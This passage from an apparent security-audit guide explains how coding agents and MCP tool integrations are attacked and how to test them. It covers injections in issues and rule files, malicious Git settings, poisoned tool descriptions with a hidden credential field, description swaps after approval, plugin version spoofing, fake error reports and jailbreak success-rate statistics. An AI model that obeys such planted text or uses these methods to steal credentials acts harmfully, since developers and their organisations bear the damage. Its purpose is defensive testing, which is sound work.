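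Other researchers have attacked agents in automated builds through ordinary issues and comments. Isbarov and colleagues cite Guan's "Comment and Control" attacks, disclosed in April 2026, which used pull-request titles, issue text and hidden comments to steal credentials from Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub's Copilot agent. In August, eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* described flaws in agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that an attacker could exploit with a single issue. All three suppliers released mitigations, though organisations with similar default configurations may still be at risk. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes a chain of exploits that started from an injection in OpenAI's own workflow for labelling Codex issues.

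### Instruction files that the owner has accepted

In the GitInject attacks, the hostile instruction file came with an unmerged pull request. A project's owner may also unknowingly adopt a hostile file, for example by copying a popular set of rules for a coding agent from a public collection. A check that ignores unmerged files won't catch a file adopted this way.

AIShellJack (2025), which Isbarov and colleagues summarise, tested attacks on the coding assistants that developers use in their editors. It delivered 314 payloads, covering 70 known attack techniques, in rule files taken from a public collection. Up to 84 percent made GitHub Copilot or Cursor run a malicious command. That figure can't be compared directly with GitInject's results from unattended builds, because it comes from 2025 products used with a developer present.

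Reading an instruction file before adopting it may not reveal everything in it. Isbarov and colleagues also mention the Rules File Backdoor (2025), which used invisible characters to hide instructions from human reviewers. Testers should search instruction files for characters that a text editor doesn't display. They should also check the agent's current documentation for other kinds of files it loads. During the GitInject study, agents began to accept guidance from custom command files and from tools written in ordinary programming languages. The researchers didn't test either as an attack route.

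### Programs that run before the model does

On 1 September 2026, the security firm Manifold Security disclosed eight flaws in seven command-line coding agents. In each case, a repository's own Git settings could name a program, and the agent would cause that program to run on the developer's machine. Manifold called the findings GitSpawn. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains how they work:

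1. A developer receives a project as a folder of files, which includes the hidden subfolder where Git keeps its settings.
2. The developer starts a coding agent in the folder.
3. The agent asks Git which version of the code it is looking at and which files have changed.
4. Git reads the project's settings. One of them is meant to speed up this search, and its value is the name of a program that finds changed files.
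5. Git runs the program with all the developer's privileges.

In goose, one of the affected agents, the security advisory says this happens with "no submitted prompt, no model call, no tool approval, no trust prompt". Claude Code and Hermes Agent ran the program before the developer answered whether they trusted the folder. Qwen Code ran it before the user logged in, and Grok Build ran it on the first keystroke.

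No defence in the model can help, because the program runs before the model receives any text. Better training, a stricter system prompt and a detector for prompt injections all act on the model's input or output. Rules that require approval for the model's commands don't apply either, because the agent itself makes this call to Git, not the model. According to OpenAI's record of one such flaw in Codex, the program ran outside the sandbox, the restricted area where Codex confines its commands.

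An ordinary clone, the copy that Git downloads from a site such as GitHub, does not include the sender's settings, so an attacker has to deliver the files in an archive, on a USB stick or through a shared or synchronised folder. The attack is therefore more likely to affect a consultant who receives clients' code as an attachment than a developer who only clones public projects.

But other flaws have worked through a cloned repository. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July that the Cursor editor looked for the Git program in several places, including the project's own folder, and would run any copy it found there. The security firm Mindgard had told Cursor about this seven months earlier, and there was still no patch. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cursor Security Bug Allowed Repositories to Execute Commands Before Trust Verification* covers a separate flaw in Cursor's command-line agent, which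 Manifold published in August. A cloned repository could run any command before Cursor asked whether the user trusted it, and the command ran outside the sandbox even when the user had turned sandboxing on. Cursor fixed the behaviour within three days but classed the report as having no security impact and published no advisory, so a firm that relied on advisories would not have known to update.

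Fixes for this kind of flaw don't always last. Microsoft fixed the same flaw in its VS Code editor in 2021. According to Sonar's *Arbitrary code execution and Claude Code CLI*, Anthropic stopped Claude Code from running the Git command before asking the user about trust, but left a related problem. That change shipped in November 2025, but Manifold found the original behaviour again in a version from June 2026, and Anthropic fixed it a second time. When Manifold retested on 1 September, Claude Code could still be exploited through a different path, and the flaws in Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build still worked. goose, Codex and Cursor had fixes by then. According to *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (paddo, 2026), five of Manifold's eight reports were duplicates, so several researchers had been finding the same problems independently.

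### What a developer accepts by trusting a folder

Most coding agents ask whether the user trusts a folder before they apply its settings. Once the user agrees, the settings can openly start programs without the model playing any part. For example, Datadog Security Labs found that a project's tool configuration could make Codex start an attacker's program before the user typed the first prompt. In Claude Code, a project could similarly change where the computer looks for programs, so that the agent's routine call to Git ran a file from the repository instead.

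Vendors may not consider this a flaw. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* demonstrates a similar attack on Claude Code and confirms that Gemini CLI, Cursor's agent and Copilot's agent behave the same way. Anthropic declined the report, saying that a user who trusts a folder has consented to its whole configuration.

This position is reasonable for a developer who has read the settings, but few people read them before answering a routine question. It is harder to defend in an automated build, where there may be nobody to ask. Adversa AI built a version of its attack for automated builds that needed no click and sent the secrets in the build machine's environment to an outside address. If a client considers trusted folders out of scope, the auditor should at least find out which builds accept that trust automatically.

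### A repository that looks clean

Scanning a repository can miss malicious code that is fetched only during setup. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* describes a demonstration from 25 June 2026 by 0DIN, a security team at Mozilla, using a repository that contained nothing obviously malicious. The routine setup steps led Claude Code to fetch and run a program hosted in DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. The program opened a connection through which an attacker could control the developer's machine.

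The model took part here, unlike in the Git settings flaws, so a more suspicious model might have stopped. But installing a project nearly always means downloading and running other people's code, and an agent that refused would be of little use to most developers. Testers should therefore record every program the agent starts and every address it contacts during set-up, because the files in the repository show only the first step.

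### The order of checks

Testing can start with the workflow files and the agent's configuration, which cost almost nothing to read, and then proceed from the settings route to the text route:

1. **List what starts the agent.** For each event, such as a new issue, a comment or an assignment, note who can cause it and which credentials the agent then receives. Include any repository those credentials can open besides the one under review.
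2. **Open a prepared folder and type nothing.** The settings name a harmless program that only writes the time to a file elsewhere on the test machine. The tester tries an archive and a clone, records whether the program ran before or after the question about trust, and repeats the check in an automated build.
3. **Find out which instruction files load.** Each candidate file asks the agent to end its answer with a different nonsense word. The tester puts one set on the main branch and another in an outsider's pull request.
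4. **Plant a similar request as text.** It goes in the title and body of an issue, in comments (including hidden ones), in pull-request descriptions, in the code and in the error messages of failed builds.
5. **Try the real harms wherever a request got through.** The tester checks whether a canary from a private repository can reach a public comment, and whether the reviewer can be made to pass a known flaw.
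6. **Ask the agent to set up a project.** One of the set-up steps fetches a harmless program from the tester's own server.
7. **Measure the cost of the longest pull request that the site accepts.**

The check on settings comes early because a failure there gives an attacker the developer's account, whatever the model does later. It is also quick, because the program either runs or doesn't, so one attempt for each version and delivery method is usually enough. Checks that involve the model need repeated runs. A firm should repeat the settings check after every update to the agent, because the flaw in Claude Code came back.

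If a nonsense word is missing from the output in the third or fourth check, the tester looks for it in the logged prompt, as with documents. A model may ignore a request about a nonsense word and still obey a plausible rule about what to review, so the harmless request can understate the danger of an instruction file. If the log shows that the file loaded from an outsider's branch, the tester should still test for the real harms.

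### Running the checks in disposable repositories

These tests need repositories that nobody else uses, because a successful attack on a build could expose real secrets. Isbarov and colleagues created a new repository for each run and deleted it at the end, so nothing from one run could affect the next. In between, they added the workflow and the test files, opened the pull request or issue, waited for the build to finish and collected the logs.

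The test repositories should belong to a separate organisation with its own credentials and spending limit. For the software company's assistant, the tester would create a public repository for the issues and pull requests, and a private one that contains only a canary. If the canary appears in a public comment, the assistant's credential gives access to more than it should, but no real code has leaked.

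The tester also needs at least two accounts, one for the owner and one for an outsider with no special rights. Isbarov and colleagues tested an attack, suggested by a model, that put instructions in the error message of a failing test, where an agent that repairs failed builds would read them. From the owner's account, the attack worked in all five runs and moved the label that marks a released version to unreviewed code. The agent never started when the attack came from an outsider's account, because GitHub leaves out information about forks that the workflow needed. A tester who used only the owner's account would have reported a serious flaw that an outsider couldn't exploit.

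It is best to judge success by the state of the repository where possible. A program can check whether a comment contains the canary, whether a label has moved or whether someone merged a pull request, and an injection can't make the program misreport what it finds.

Each live run took the researchers one or two minutes to prepare, so revising an attack many times was slow. They shortened the work by rebuilding the model's prompt from the workflow file and trying new wordings directly on the model, which took under five seconds per attempt. A promising wording then needed one live run to confirm that it worked on GitHub. This shortcut suits the text route but can't test the settings route, which doesn't involve the model.

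Public test repositories carry a small risk because strangers and their agents can read them. Private repositories avoid this risk, but outsiders can't contribute to them in the same way, so they may not reproduce the conditions being tested. A reasonable compromise is to use public repositories with harmless payloads and delete each one as soon as the logs are saved. After the last run, the tester revokes the test credentials, deletes the outsider's forks and discards the machine on which the agent opened the prepared folders.

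## Testing third-party tools and their descriptions

A firm can connect an agent to third-party tools, such as an issue tracker or an error log. Each tool comes with a description written by its supplier, which the model normally reads even if the tool is never used. Testers therefore have to examine the description as well as what the tool does.

### How a description reaches the model

Many applications connect to outside tools through MCP, the common standard introduced earlier. The project behind it, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits in July. The specification page Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) sets out the exchange between an application and an MCP server:

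1. The application requests the server's list of tools.
2. The server returns each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which defines the inputs the tool accepts.
3. The application puts these definitions in the model's prompt, often next to definitions from other servers.
4. The user makes a request, and the model may then call one of the tools.

A harmful description can take effect from the third step, before the model has called any tool. Suppose the software company connects its assistant to a supplier's tool for looking up software licences. The tool's description includes a "compliance rule" requiring every public comment to quote a certain private file. A developer then asks the assistant to answer an issue unrelated to licences. The model has already read the rule and may follow it by using the ordinary commenting tool to post a comment that quotes the file.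 The licence tool never runs, so its log is empty and an approval screen for it would never appear.

The supplier can also put text in the schema's descriptions of inputs and in optional annotations, which make claims about the tool's behaviour. Under the specification, applications are not to trust these annotations unless they trust the server. Servers can also supply free-text "instructions" for the model on how to use them (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The tester should record the input descriptions, annotations and instructions.

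The list of tools may change over time or depend on the credential the application presents. A tester who requests the list only from an administrator's account could miss a description that ordinary users' assistants receive.

### Six faults and a test for each

In these tests, the tester controls a harmless server that stands in for the supplier's.

| Fault | Test | Evidence of failure |
|---|---|---|
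| Instructions in a description | Add an unnecessary text input and an instruction to fill it from a test file, then ask for the tool | The file's canary arrives at the test server |
| A description changed after approval | Approve a clean description, then replace it | The new text reaches the model without anyone approving it |
| One tool's text alters the use of another | Put a rule about public comments in the licence tool's description, then ask only for a comment | The comment follows the rule |
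| A name that imitates a trusted tool | Offer a second tool with the same name or a similar one | The test server receives a call meant for the trusted tool |
| Harmful text in a tool's result | Keep the description clean and return an instruction in the answer | The agent acts on the instruction |
| An ordinary flaw in the server's code | Send malformed or unauthorised requests straight to a copy of the server, without a model | The server returns or changes something that it should have protected |

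The security firm Invariant Labs coined the term "tool poisoning" in 2025 for malicious instructions in a tool's description. Researchers also use the term when the instructions affect a different tool. An audit report should identify both the tool that supplied the text and the tool that was used to cause the harm, because the audited company may otherwise restrict the wrong one.

One server's tool can imitate another's because MCP requires tool names to be unique only within a single server. Two servers can each offer a tool called "search", and the servers themselves may share a name. The specification recommends that applications tell such tools apart, for example by adding a server identifier to each tool's name. The tester should connect the two servers in both orders, since an application might keep only the first or last tool it loaded with a given name. The tester should also check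 whether the approval screen shows which server will receive the call.

### How readily models obey a poisoned description

In *MCPTox*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran the first large test of tool poisoning. They collected 353 real tools from 45 working MCP servers and wrote 1,348 malicious test cases, although the counts listed for the three types of attack add up to 1,497. In each case, they added one poisoned tool to a server's legitimate ones, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded which tools it tried to call. They counted an attack as successful only if the model used a legitimate tool to do the harm.

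The attack success rate averaged 36.5 percent across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1 percent for Qwen3-14b with its reasoning mode off to 72.8 percent for OpenAI's o1-mini. Newer models have replaced all the tested models, which included GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so these rates are a poor guide to how vulnerable a product on sale now is.

The most successful type of attack changed one detail of an action that the user had requested. For example, when the user asked the agent to send an email, a rule in an unrelated tool's description replaced the recipient's address with the attacker's. These attacks succeeded 46.7 percent of the time on average. Testers therefore need to check the arguments of each call as well as which tools the agent called.

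Small changes in the setup had large effects:

- **Reasoning mode.** The success rate on Qwen3-8b was 14.0 percent with reasoning off and 41.8 percent with it on. The tester should record this setting along with the model's version.
- **Emphatic wording.** Marking the malicious instruction as important raised the average rate by only two percentage points, but the average hid opposite effects. For attacks that changed an argument, the rate rose from 68.3 to 78.1 percent on GPT-4o mini and fell from 47.7 to 6.4 percent on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A tester who tried only the emphatic version on Claude would have thought it much safer than it was.
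- **Where the text appears.** Attacks written for tool results almost never worked when the researchers moved them into descriptions. On Qwen3-8b with reasoning on, the rate was 0.1 percent. Wang and colleagues suspect that these attacks failed because they gave no condition for when to act, whereas an effective description names an occasion, an action and a plausible reason.

Attacks rarely failed because the model recognised them. Usually, the model just ignored the malicious text. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3 percent. In 18.9 percent of the failures, the model tried to call the poisoned tool itself, which the researchers counted as a failure because it was not stealthy. An auditor should record these calls separately, since the description did influence the model and calling a malicious tool can be harmful.

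Wang and colleagues also found that more capable models were often easier to manipulate because they followed instructions better. That pattern may not hold for newer models. In the GitInject tests of instruction files, GPT-5 followed the planted text, but the later GPT-5.4 did not.

### What the application shows and checks

*MCPTox* tests only models, but an application may inspect a description before the model reads it or ask the user before a tool runs. In *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared seven applications in November 2025: Claude Desktop, Claude Code, Cursor, Cline, Continue, Gemini CLI and Langflow. They tried to make each one read sensitive files, log the user's tool calls, create a phishing link and run an external program.

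In the first attack, the poisoned tool was presented as a way to add two numbers, but it also accepted a text field called "sidenote". Its description contained an instruction to copy credentials from the user's files into that field without mentioning it. A person reading the schema could spot the problem, because adding two numbers doesn't require a text field. But five of the seven applications ran no automatic check on the description before passing it to the model.

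The approval screen was a weak second check. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every input, but users had to scroll sideways to see all of a long one, so they could click "Approve" without seeing stolen credentials in the hidden part. Testers can test for this by putting a canary at the end of a long input and taking a screenshot of what a user sees without scrolling.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the choice of application matters more than the choice of model. Their evidence is limited, because the models varied too. Four of the applications ran Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of them alongside a Grok model, while Langflow used Claude Opus 4, Gemini CLI used Gemini 2.5 Pro and Cursor used its default mix. The finding that most applications didn't check tool descriptions depends on the application's version rather than the model, and all seven versions are now more than a year old.

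A companion paper, *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026), rates the same seven applications by their design and known vulnerabilities. It rates an application as low risk if the application keeps operator, user and tool text in separate contexts, requires a person's approval before running a tool, and limits how many tools the model can call in a row by itself. These are good features to ask a supplier about, but the hidden sidenote is a reason to test the approval screen before giving the application credit for it.

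### Plugin4Shell, and code that changes after review

The tool a firm runs may differ from the one it approved. Plugins make this more likely because one installation can add many parts. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) announces support for an open standard for plugins that bundle MCP servers with skills, which are saved instructions for particular tasks. Red Hat (2026) warns that every part of a Claude Code plugin has all the user's permissions and runs outside any sandbox, although the user agreed only to the installation. Reinstalling a plugin fetches whatever its project's main branch contains at that moment.

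Plugin marketplaces try to keep unreviewed code from reaching users by pinning each plugin to an approved version. A reviewer approves the version, and the marketplace records its commit hash, a 40-character code that identifies it. Every user's agent should then install exactly the approved code.

On 17 September 2026, the security firm AIR published *Plugin4Shell*, which reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but didn't check that they had received it. Constantin (2026) explains in *Plugin4Shell* that Git lets a project's owner give a branch almost any name, including one identical to a commit hash. If a branch and a version have the same name, Git uses the branch. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could therefore put different code on such a branch, and the agent would install it but report that it had installed the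 approved version. Gemini CLI had a slightly different fault with the same result.

The victim only needed to have the plugin installed. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, but AIR had earlier reported that repository takeovers had affected 925 skills already in use by 134,000 agents.

The fix was to compare the installed version with the pinned one and stop if they differed. Anthropic made this change in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not fixed Copilot, and Google did not intend to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

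AIR benefits from the claim that other marketplaces could not fully solve the problem, because it sells a plugin marketplace and a filter that it says the flaw did not affect. The claim is still convincing, because the agent chooses which code to install after the marketplace's role ends, so the missing check belonged in the agent. A marketplace could accept only plugins hosted on sites that reject misleading branch names, but this would not have protected Gemini CLI.

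An auditor can test for the fault with a harmless plugin in a disposable repository. The auditor pins the plugin to one version, creates the naming conflict, installs the plugin and compares the installed files with the reviewed copy. The version number that the agent displays can't confirm which code it installed, because the affected agents displayed the pinned version number even when they had installed different code.

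### Agentjacking, and text that arrives through a genuine tool

A tool can be dangerous even if its supplier is honest and its description is harmless. GitLost and the "agentjacking" attack that Tenet Security disclosed in June 2026 are examples. Agentjacking used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software so developers can fix the faults.

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes how the attack works. Websites that use Sentry contain a public key that lets visitors' browsers send error reports. An attacker copies the key and sends a false report containing a command formatted to look like Sentry's own advice on fixing the error. When a developer later asks a coding agent to fix the outstanding errors, the agent fetches the report through Sentry's MCP server and runs the command with the developer's privileges.

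Tenet reported an 85 percent success rate across agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. The Next Web's *Agentjacking* specifies that this was in controlled tests. The combined figure doesn't show how any one agent performed. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could use to send them a false report, but that count doesn't show how many have an agent that would act on one.

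The agents ran the command even when their prompts told them to ignore untrusted data, so an auditor should not accept an instruction in the system prompt as a fix. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and declined to make a fundamental change, but it added a filter for one particular string. A tester should write new wording, because the filter may block Tenet's original text without stopping an attacker who rephrases it.

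SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* says that AI assistants at more than 100 companies ran Tenet's test code. To test a client's agent, an auditor can create a separate Sentry project, send it a false error report that suggests running a harmless program that writes a marker file, and ask the agent to fix the error. If the file appears, the attack worked.

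The tester should then look for other connected services that accept text from strangers, such as support forms, customer reviews and website analytics. A service may require a login to read its data but let anyone add to it. The firm may overlook this when deciding which tools to trust, because the data appears to come from its own account.

### Flaws in the server's code

An MCP server is a program, so it can have the same flaws as other software. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, separates familiar threats that AI makes worse from attacks that are new. Huang and colleagues cite a study of 1,899 open-source servers by Hasan and colleagues, who found general security vulnerabilities in 7.2 percent and tool poisoning in 5.5 percent. A firm that looked only for malicious tool descriptions would miss the general vulnerabilities, which were more common in that study.

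Testers can look for these flaws without a model, which makes the results easier to reproduce. They call each tool directly with inputs it should reject, such as a file path outside the permitted folder or an identifier that belongs to another customer. If the server is open source, they can test their own copy without needing the supplier's permission.

Credentials need a separate test with two users. Schneider points out in *Why MCP security is different* that the protocol doesn't inherently identify the requesting user to the server. A server that holds one powerful credential may therefore give every user the same access. The tester stores a canary that only the first user may read, then requests it as the second user. If the server returns the canary, the fault is in the server or its configuration, and a more cautious model wouldn't fix it.

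The July 2026 version of the protocol no longer keeps sessions, according to the list of changes from Model Context Protocol (2026). A server that needs to keep information between calls therefore returns an identifier, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back later. The specification says the server should check the caller's authority every time it receives an identifier. Another important test is therefore to create a basket as one user and try to open it as another. Akamai (2026) lists unauthorised access to customer data among the risks of this version's new features, which also include interactive screens and background tasks.

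### What a scan of descriptions cannot establish

Some products scan tool descriptions for suspicious instructions. This is cheap and can catch crude attacks, but a clean scan leaves several questions open.

Scanning a tool's description can't establish that the tool does what the description says. A tool that looks up licences might return the correct ones and also send every query to a competitor. The scan also doesn't cover the results that the tool will return. The description of Sentry's tool could pass any scan, because the hostile text arrived later in an error report.

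A scan may also miss a malicious rule that looks like a normal business practice. For example, a rule that sends copies of all emails to an archive could be legitimate or an attempt to steal them, depending on who owns the archive's address. A stricter scanner would flag many harmless descriptions, since suppliers often need to tell a model when to use a tool and what to do first.

When a scan finds a suspicious instruction, the tester still has to test whether the application follows it. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the same set of attacks succeeded about 5 to 73 percent of the time, depending on the model. The finding is worth reporting either way, but the firm needs to know whether the attack works against its product or is only a reason to distrust the supplier.

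Finally, a scan covers only the text that the server returned to the scanning account at the time of the scan. A malicious server could wait until users had called a tool several times before changing its description. The specification forbids servers from changing the tool list as a side effect of other requests, but an attacker can break that rule.

### Recording the text and checking access

The tester first requests the full list of tools directly from each server, once for every type of account. Long lists come in several parts, and a harmful description could be in the last one. The tester then compares three versions of each definition: the one the server sent, the one in the logged prompt and the one on the user's screen. If the model receives text that the user isn't shown, the tester reports it as a finding even if the text is harmless, because the user had no chance to review it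 before approving the tool.

Next, the tester calculates a hash of each tool definition, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. Hashing each tool separately is best, because a server might return the same tools in a different order. The tester also keeps the full text, because a hash doesn't show what changed.

The tester also lists the credentials that each server holds and the permissions it has on the machine where it runs. A server installed on a developer's laptop may be able to read every file the developer can, regardless of how its tools are described. The tester can place canaries in files and environment variables that the tools don't need, then watch the server's network traffic during ordinary use for signs that it reads and sends them.

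Then the tester replaces the supplier's server with the harmless one, copying the real names, descriptions and schemas exactly. The assistant should perform its usual tasks as it did with the original server. If it doesn't, the copy is incomplete and later results could be misleading. Once the copy works, the tester introduces the faults one at a time. For example, to test whether the licence tool can affect public comments, the tester adds a rule that every comment should end with a particular reference number. The tester then compares the comments with ones written without the rule, and checks the log to see whether the licence tool ran.

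### Changing a description after approval

The last test is to change a tool's approved description. Security researchers call this a "rug pull" when a supplier does it maliciously. Several proposals would make such changes easier to detect. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025) designed an extension to MCP that verifies a supplier's identity and prevents changes to the text of each version of a tool's definition. MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026) describes a proposal to make servers publish a fingerprint for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May, and the list of changes in July's version of MCP does not include it. A malicious supplier could publish a new fingerprint with its new text, so the application would still have to compare the new fingerprint with the approved one.

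This test can mislead if the tester checks too soon. The server sets how long the application may reuse a stored tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. A tester who changes a description and checks again after one minute may see the old text and wrongly conclude that the application blocked the change.

A server can also send a notice that its list has changed. The Python kit from Model Context Protocol discards the stored list when it receives such a notice, but applications vary. In a thread on Cursor's user forum, *MCP*, users complained that the editor didn't act on these notices during a session. A malicious supplier has no reason to send one, so the tester should try the change both with and without a notice, then wait for the stored list to expire and start a new session. The possible outcomes are:

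| What the application does | How to interpret it |
|---|---|
| Keeps the old text in this session and loads the new text in the next | The change is only delayed, and nobody has approved it |
| Loads the new text without telling anyone | One approval covers anything the supplier writes later |
| Displays a notice that the tool has changed | The user knows about the change but can't judge it without seeing both versions |
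| Blocks the tool and its text until someone approves the difference | The check works for the part of the definition that the tester changed |

The tester should repeat the change in each part of the definition, because a product may check only some of them. *mcpseal*, a free tool that blocks changed definitions, fingerprints the name, description and input schema. A supplier could instead change the server's general instructions, which may also reach the model.

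## Running the tests and interpreting the numbers

Most of the tests described so far produce an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by all attempts. A model's rate can vary widely with the test conditions. VentureBeat reports an extreme example from the system card (the developer's published report on a model's tests) for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. Neither test used extra safeguards. The coding result would badly mislead a firm whose assistant controls a browser.

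### Fixed and adaptive attacks

Testers who use fixed attacks send a prepared list and count how many work. In an adaptive attack, a person or program reads the response to each failed attempt, rewrites the text and tries again until something works or the budget runs out. Some testers combine the two by revising attacks against one model and then sending the final texts unchanged to another.

| Attack | What testers do | What a low success rate supports |
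|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Send the same list to every version | These particular attacks mostly fail |
| Transferred | Perfect the attacks on another model, then send them unchanged | Attacks prepared elsewhere mostly fail at the first try |
| Adaptive | Revise the attacks against the product itself | Testers with this skill, budget and feedback mostly failed |

Fixed attacks are best for comparing two versions of a product, because both versions receive the same texts, but they are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could do. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested three recent Anthropic models with automated jailbreaks covering 7,826 harmful requests. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and adaptive attacks accounted for most of the successes. In an earlier version of the paper, *Jailbreak Surface of Frontier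 Large Language Models* (2026), the strongest adaptive program got Claude Opus 4.8 to comply with 11.5 percent of the requests. These rates don't carry over to planted documents, because in a jailbreak the attacker is the user. But an auditor still has reason to distrust a clean result from a fixed list of attacks, since adaptive ones might succeed.

Suppliers' figures are hard to compare because suppliers test with different kinds of attack. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive attacker succeeded against Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 31.5 percent of attempts without safeguards and 0.5 percent with them. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks, which corresponds to a success rate of about 3.7 percent. By these figures, GPT-5.5 looks safer than Opus 4.8 without safeguards and less safe than Opus 4.8 with them, but neither comparison is sound.

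In an adaptive test, the tester needs to get the same feedback a real attacker would get. If the tester reads every log and uses it to revise the attack, the result applies to a better-informed attacker than a stranger who emails an invoice and never sees the reply.

Testing defences separately can also show which one failed. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge* (2025) describes a contest in which every combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. Some levels used a single defence, such as a text classifier or a second model acting as judge, and others used all the defences together. The two models in the contest are now old, but an auditor can borrow the design by attacking the feature with one defence switched on at a time.

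### People and programs as attackers

A program can make thousands of attack attempts overnight and follow the same procedure each time. Isbarov and colleagues' framework, for example, includes an optional attacker model that rewrites an injection based only on whether the last one worked. The scoring rule limits which attacks such a program searches for. If the rule counts only stolen credentials, it won't direct the program toward attacks that produce a misleading code review.

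People are better at finding new approaches, although few of them do. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed a public competition in which 464 people attacked AI agents, and grouped successful attacks that differed by only a few words. The largest group contained 63 attacks, all written by one person, and they worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models.

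In a short audit, people can look for new kinds of attack while a program generates variations of the promising ones. The report should give the hours people spent as well as the number of attempts the program made, because even 10,000 attempts test only one idea if they are all variations of it.

### Simulated and live tools

A simulated test replaces real tools with imitations that return prepared or model-written answers. It takes few resources and can't send a real email. But whether an attack works may depend on something the simulation leaves out.

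Isbarov and colleagues compared three published benchmarks, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, with live runs of agents in automated builds on GitHub. The comparison covered 69 attack channels, each a combination of an attack, a model and a user's task. Fourteen channels worked in the live runs and 55 failed.

| Benchmark | Live successes it missed | Live failures it counted as successes | Agreement with live results |
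|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 10 of 14 (71.4%) | 8 of 55 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 of 14 (100%) | 0 of 55 | 79.7% |

The benchmarks that agreed most often with the live results missed every working attack. They predicted failure in all 69 cases and were right in 55, or 79.7 percent. An auditor given an accuracy figure for a testing product should therefore ask how many working attacks the product missed.

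The misses occurred because the simulated command line had no real build machine behind it. When a model obeyed an injection and looked for a stored credential, the simulation returned nothing and recorded a failed attack. On GitHub, the same command returned a live credential. AgentDojo's false alarms were attacks that it counted as successful but that a real build machine would have stopped by hiding a secret from the agent's commands or blocking outgoing traffic.

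Isbarov and colleagues caution that these benchmarks were not designed to imitate automated builds, and that a simulator with the missing details would do better. Their choice of attacks also widened the gap. Of the ten attack tasks, six relied on features found only on a real build machine, and the machine's restrictions would block two. The 71.4 percent is therefore not a general miss rate for AgentDojo. It also rests on only 14 working channels, so its 95 percent interval runs from 45 to 88 percent.

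UK AISI's *CodeIPI* tests coding agents with real command-line tools inside a closed container, which holds planted canaries and has no outside network connection. This can show that an agent looked for a secret and tried to send it, but not whether the firm's own network rules would have stopped the data from leaving.

Simulated tools are good enough for comparing models or choosing which attacks to try first. Before reporting that a path is safe or that an attack works, the tester should run the attack on a live copy of the application.

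### Deciding whether an attack worked

A model may request a harmful action that the application then blocks. One tester might count this as a successful attack because the model obeyed, and another as a failed attack because the application didn't carry out the action. Both results are useful, but they need separate rates, one for how often the model requests a harmful action and one for how often the application carries it out.

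A program can check the actual state of the system, as in the repository tests, but a person or a second model has to judge harms such as a misleading review.

The judging rule can change the attack success rate. The earlier version of the jailbreak study counted an attack as successful if at least two of three judge models agreed, while the later version required four of five. Readers comparing rates between the two versions need to allow for the stricter rule.

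Small judging errors matter most when successes are rare. Suppose five of 1,000 attempts succeed, a rate of 0.5 percent, and the judge wrongly counts 1 percent of the failures as successes. This adds about ten false successes and triples the measured rate to about 1.5 percent. With so few reported successes, a person can check every one. Missed successes are harder to find among nearly a thousand apparent failures, so the person should also read a random sample of those.

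### What a small sample can establish

If all five attempts fail, the observed success rate is zero, but the true rate could be much higher. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the result. At the usual 95 percent level, about 95 of 100 repeated tests would produce a range that contains the true rate.

The simplest textbook interval doesn't work here, because after zero successes it runs from zero to zero. Isbarov and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which handles small samples and extreme results better. For an observed rate p̂ in n attempts, its two ends are

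(p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With no successes, the lower end is zero and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 0 of 5, that is 3.84/(5 + 3.84) = 0.434, which is the 43 percent limit mentioned earlier for the failed attacks on GitHub.

In the WithSecure webmail example, 19 of 60 emails succeeded. Here p̂ is 0.317, z²/2n is 0.032, the part after the ± is 0.122 and the divisor is 1.064. The interval runs from (0.317 + 0.032 − 0.122)/1.064 to (0.317 + 0.032 + 0.122)/1.064, or about 21 to 44 percent.

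| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0 to 43.4% |
| 19 of 60 | 31.7% | 21 to 44% |
| 0 of 72 | 0% | 0 to 5.1% |
| 0 of 720 | 0% | 0 to 0.5% |

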